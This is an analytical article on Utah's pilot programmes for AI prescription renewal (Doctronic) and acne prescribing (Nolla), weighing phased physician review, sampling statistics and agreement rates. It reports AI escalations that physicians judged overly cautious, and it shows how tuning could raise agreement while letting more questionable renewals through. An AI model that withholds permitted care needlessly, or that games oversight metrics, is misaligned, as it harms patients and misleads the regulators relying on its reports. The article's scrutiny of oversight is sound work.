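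Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and Doctronic must label the renewals so that pharmacists know an AI system produced them. The system also escalates a case when it finds conflicting information, signs of a complication, or complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds". Schedule B does not give those thresholds, so readers cannot use it to check whether they reflect the relative harm of a bad renewal and a needless referral.

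### 250 patients in total

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives a renewal |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Published accounts differ on the size of the first phase. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes it as the first 250 renewals of each drug class. Schedule B puts it at 250 patients in total, as does Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, which summarises a commentary by the health-law scholar Michelle Mello.

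Dinsmore's version would require 250 checked renewals in each of the nine drug classes, or 2,250 in total, before the system could act alone in every class. Under the actual rule, physicians might check very few renewals of the riskier drugs. If 12 of the 250 patients took blood thinners and the system handled all 12 correctly, its failure rate on those drugs could still be as high as 22%. With 250 correct renewals in that class, that upper limit would fall to 1.2%.

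Schedule B also doesn't specify how well the system must perform to advance. It lists benchmarks for phase one, including the share of requests the AI approves and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no pass mark for either. As written, phase one ends after 250 patients, whatever the physicians found. The Office can still add safeguards or end the agreement, but without a pass mark, the state and the company could disagree about whether a given agreement rate was good enough. The approval rate doesn't measure safety, because a careless system would approve more requests.

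Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company reviews a 10% sample of cases. About 900 of the next 1,000 patients would then go without a review that Schedule B requires. The company would need the state's approval for this change, which the Office's director can give by amending the plan in writing.

### The monthly reports

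Each month, Doctronic must report how many renewals its system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed, with separate rates for acceptances and denials. It must also submit redacted examples from a random sample and report complaints and any harm it learns of. Doctronic could miss a lot of harm, because a hospital treating a patient for a bleed may have no reason to contact the company.

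About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated disagreements between its system and clinicians from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

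The lack of serious incidents is reassuring about the service as a whole, but it is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone. A licensed practitioner had to authorise every renewal, so the practitioner could block a dangerous recommendation before it harmed the patient.

### The first five months

The state published five months of results in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and in 97% either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate. The system escalated the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% "overly cautious". For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

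| The system's decision | The physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, but the second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither accepted it on the information available | 22 |
| Escalated | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated | Overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with the system on 848 of 1,000 requests, or 85%. Counting the second opinions raises this to 89%.

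In its proposal before the launch, Doctronic had cited a much higher figure, 99.2%, for how often the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's. It came from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone, which Doctronic's two founders co-wrote with others. In the study, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so the 99.2% figure partly reflects different diagnoses that led to similar treatment.

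The study did not test prescription renewals, so the lower agreement in the trial doesn't show that the system got worse. Agreement on how to treat a sore throat is poor evidence that a system will correctly stop renewing a heart drug. The trial's 91% was more relevant to the state, although that figure is uncertain too. If it came from 180 recommended renewals (72% of 250), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 95%.

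### What the agreement rate measures

An agreement rate doesn't measure accuracy, since the physician and the system could both miss an interaction with a drug that the patient forgot to mention. The physicians were also reviewing decisions the system had already made, so automation bias could have raised their agreement, as it did among the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions on mammograms.

The 97% agreement rate may also be too high, because a second physician reviewed a recommended renewal only if the first had asked for more information. The second review could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. Second physicians disagreed with the first in about two-thirds of these cases, so they would probably also have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first physician accepted. If they had objected to 5% of those, about 33 more renewals would have been in dispute.

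Doctronic could fairly reply that no system could agree with all physicians, because physicians disagree with each other. That is a good reason to measure how often two physicians agree when they assess the same requests independently, without seeing the AI's answer. A system that agrees with each of them on 89% of requests is doing about as well as a colleague if they agree with each other on 90%, but much worse if they agree on 98%.

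### Escalating too often and too seldom

A single agreement rate also combines two errors with very different consequences. Escalating too often wastes physicians' time and may make the patient wait longer for a drug, while escalating too rarely may let a patient keep taking a drug that they should have stopped.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after the findings about excessive caution. According to the table, 1,000 requests in phase three would give physicians about 280 escalations and up to 72 sampled renewals to review. The company might want to make the change because 87 of the escalations would be needless, about a quarter of the physicians' work.

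But tuning can improve the agreement rate while making the system more dangerous. Suppose the company cuts needless escalations from 87 to 44, but the number of renewals that neither physician accepts rises from 22 to 44. Total disagreements would fall from 109 to 88, and agreement would rise from 89% to 91%. The company could report progress even though twice as many patients would get a questionable renewal.

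The state receives separate rates for acceptances and denials, so it could notice this. A gate should have a separate limit for each type of error, with a much stricter one for questionable renewals. Reviewers should also record how serious each error was, because 44 unnecessary renewals of vitamin D matter less than one of a blood thinner.

### From full review to a sample

Even a perfect first phase would leave considerable uncertainty about the failure rate. By the rule of three, if none of 250 patients had a failure, we could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1.2%. The limit for wrong renewals is higher, because the system can make that mistake only when it recommends renewal. If it recommended renewal for 180 of the 250 patients and was right every time, up to about 1.7% of its renewal recommendations could still be wrong in the long run.

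Many patients have several conditions, and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that people often return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. One patient's renewals are not independent, since the system might misunderstand the same kidney problem each time, so it is sensible that Schedule B counts patients rather than renewals.

The second phase would provide much stronger evidence. If the next 1,000 patients also had no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for all 1,250 would be about 0.24%. But physicians would review these cases after the pharmacy had received the renewal, and Schedule B sets no deadline for the review. A patient with a 30-day supply might finish it before anyone noticed a mistake.

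In phase three, a random 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including any particular wrong renewal. The chance that it includes at least one of $k$ wrong renewals is $1 - 0.9^k$. The table compares this with the chance for a 5% sample, the smallest that Schedule B allows.

| Wrong renewals in a month | Chance that a 5% sample includes one | Chance that a 10% sample includes one |
|---|---|---|
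| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 30 | 79% | 96% |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong renewal. If reviewers catch 80% of them, the chance of finding an isolated mistake in a 10% sample falls to 8%.

Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how often a system fails, but it does little to protect individual patients. If 22 renewals a month were as questionable as those in the first five months, a 10% sample would include about two, and the other 20 patients would keep taking the drug. Doctronic could reach some of them by searching its log for cases similar to each sampled error. If the system had misread one brand's label, for example, staff could find every other patient who uploaded that label.

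The company could also review a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs. If it made 720 renewals a month, 36 of them for blood thinners, physicians could review all 36 and 5% of the rest. That would take about 70 reviews, roughly as many as a flat 10% sample, but physicians would see fewer renewals of safer drugs.

### The licensing board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's trial. The board objected that it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. Its letter also referred to "financial motivations", which the state disputed.

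The state refused to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), dated the next day, pointed out that a physician was reviewing every refill in the first phase and that the board's role is advisory. News From The States reports that officials also said several medical professionals had reviewed the trial before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions.

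The physician's review was a good reason not to suspend the trial at once. If physicians were checking every renewal carefully, suspension would have prevented little harm. But the review is a weak defence of the later phases, because that protection ends after 250 patients. The state would have had a stronger answer if Schedule B had specified what results would keep the system in phase one.

The objections continued after the first results came out. On 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

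The state has since changed how it vets proposals. Zach Boyd, director of the Utah Office of AI Policy, told Fierce Healthcare that the Office had set up a joint working group with the board. According to the Office, board members in a working group now comment on proposals, and new proposals will also go to outside evaluators. These steps address the board's complaint that it was left out, but the board still can't stop a trial by itself.

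### Who reviews, and with what information

The physicians whose judgements produced the 91% and 97% figures worked for Doctronic. They may have been honest, but their employer benefits if they approve most renewals and call many escalations overcautious. A physician who wants the trial to advance might also resolve doubtful cases in the system's favour more readily.

The Office has begun an independent review. The outside reviewers should judge some cases where the earlier answers agreed, as well as those where they differed, without seeing those answers.

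Even independent reviewers could miss mistakes if they had only the information the AI had collected. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's existing health record from their in-person provider. It weighs the benefits of having the record against how much information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions.

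The main argument for access to health records is that patients don't always know their own medical history. People who take metformin, a diabetes drug, need occasional kidney tests. Doctronic's system asks whether they have had the appropriate tests, but a patient can truthfully answer yes without knowing that the last result was poor, which the health record might show.

However, human clinicians also renew prescriptions with incomplete information, and Doctronic's proposal notes that they often do so without contact with the patient. Requiring the full record could also exclude people whose old clinic is slow to release it, who may most need a quick renewal. But the comparison with ordinary practice is fair only if the clinician has no more information than the AI, and a patient's regular doctor may remember the kidney test or have it in the clinic's files.

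The state could test how often the full record changes a physician's decision. For a random sample of approved renewals, physicians would first decide using only the AI's information, then read the full record and decide again. A general requirement to provide records would be hard to justify if they changed one decision in 1,000, but if they changed one in 20, the system would be missing too much to run alone. If the rate differed by drug, the state could require records only for drugs that need regular tests.

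### Nolla's acne trial

Nolla Health began a one-year trial in Utah on 5 October 2026. Its system has a harder task than Doctronic's in one respect, because it has to assess the patient's skin and choose a first treatment rather than rely on a clinician's earlier decision. The possible harm is smaller, because the system treats only mild to moderate acne in adults and can prescribe only medicines applied to the skin. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's clinicians handle other medicines, and that members of the licensing board helped develop the trial.

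Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The table compares the two trials using Schedule B and Nolla's own description, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Physicians review decisions for the first 250 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients |
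| Full review afterwards | The next 1,000 patients, with no deadline | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Final stage | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect |
| Minimum time | None | Four weeks for stage one and eight for stage two |
| Conditions for advancing | Patient count, with no pass mark | Safety targets including 95% agreement and no serious adverse events, plus the state's written approval |

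Nolla's condition for moving to the next stage is clearer and gives the state an explicit decision to make. Its weekly reviews should also catch a wrong cream sooner. However, its first stage has only 100 patients, and seeing no serious adverse events among them would rule out only rates above about 3%. Serious harm from skin creams is probably much rarer than that, so a system could easily meet this condition while choosing poor treatments.

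The agreement target is therefore more demanding, but how hard it is to meet depends on how Nolla counts agreement. If each of the two physicians independently agrees with the AI on 96% of cases, both agree on about 92% and at least one agrees on nearly all of them. The system would fail if both physicians had to agree and pass if one were enough. Doctronic's results would likewise miss a 95% target if only the first physician's view counted (91%) and meet it if agreement from either physician were enough (97%).

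A system whose true agreement rate is 93% also has about a 29% chance of scoring at least 95 out of 100 by luck. Physicians could discover the lower rate from the additional cases in the second stage, but patients will already have the treatments by then.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests could have exposed many common errors, but they are less informative about how the system handles photographs that patients take in a badly lit bathroom. A silent trial could have checked this before the system issued any prescriptions.

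### Where the trials stand

Doctronic's trial was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its original 12-month term ended on 24 October 2026, and the agreement allowed one extension of up to 12 months.

Under its minimum periods, Nolla's trial could not leave stage one before 2 November or start sampling before 28 December 2026. In early December, physicians must therefore still be reviewing every prescription, before or after the patient receives it.

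Utah is already drafting permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill that the Office posted on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. The bill divides clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts within an approved protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose patients, treat them and prescribe drugs "without meaningful review".

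To count as meaningful, a review must take place before the patient receives the output, and a licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual". Even a careful check by a physician would not count if it came a week after the renewal. Under the draft, both companies' systems would stop receiving meaningful review when they left their first stage, even though physicians would still check every case in the second.
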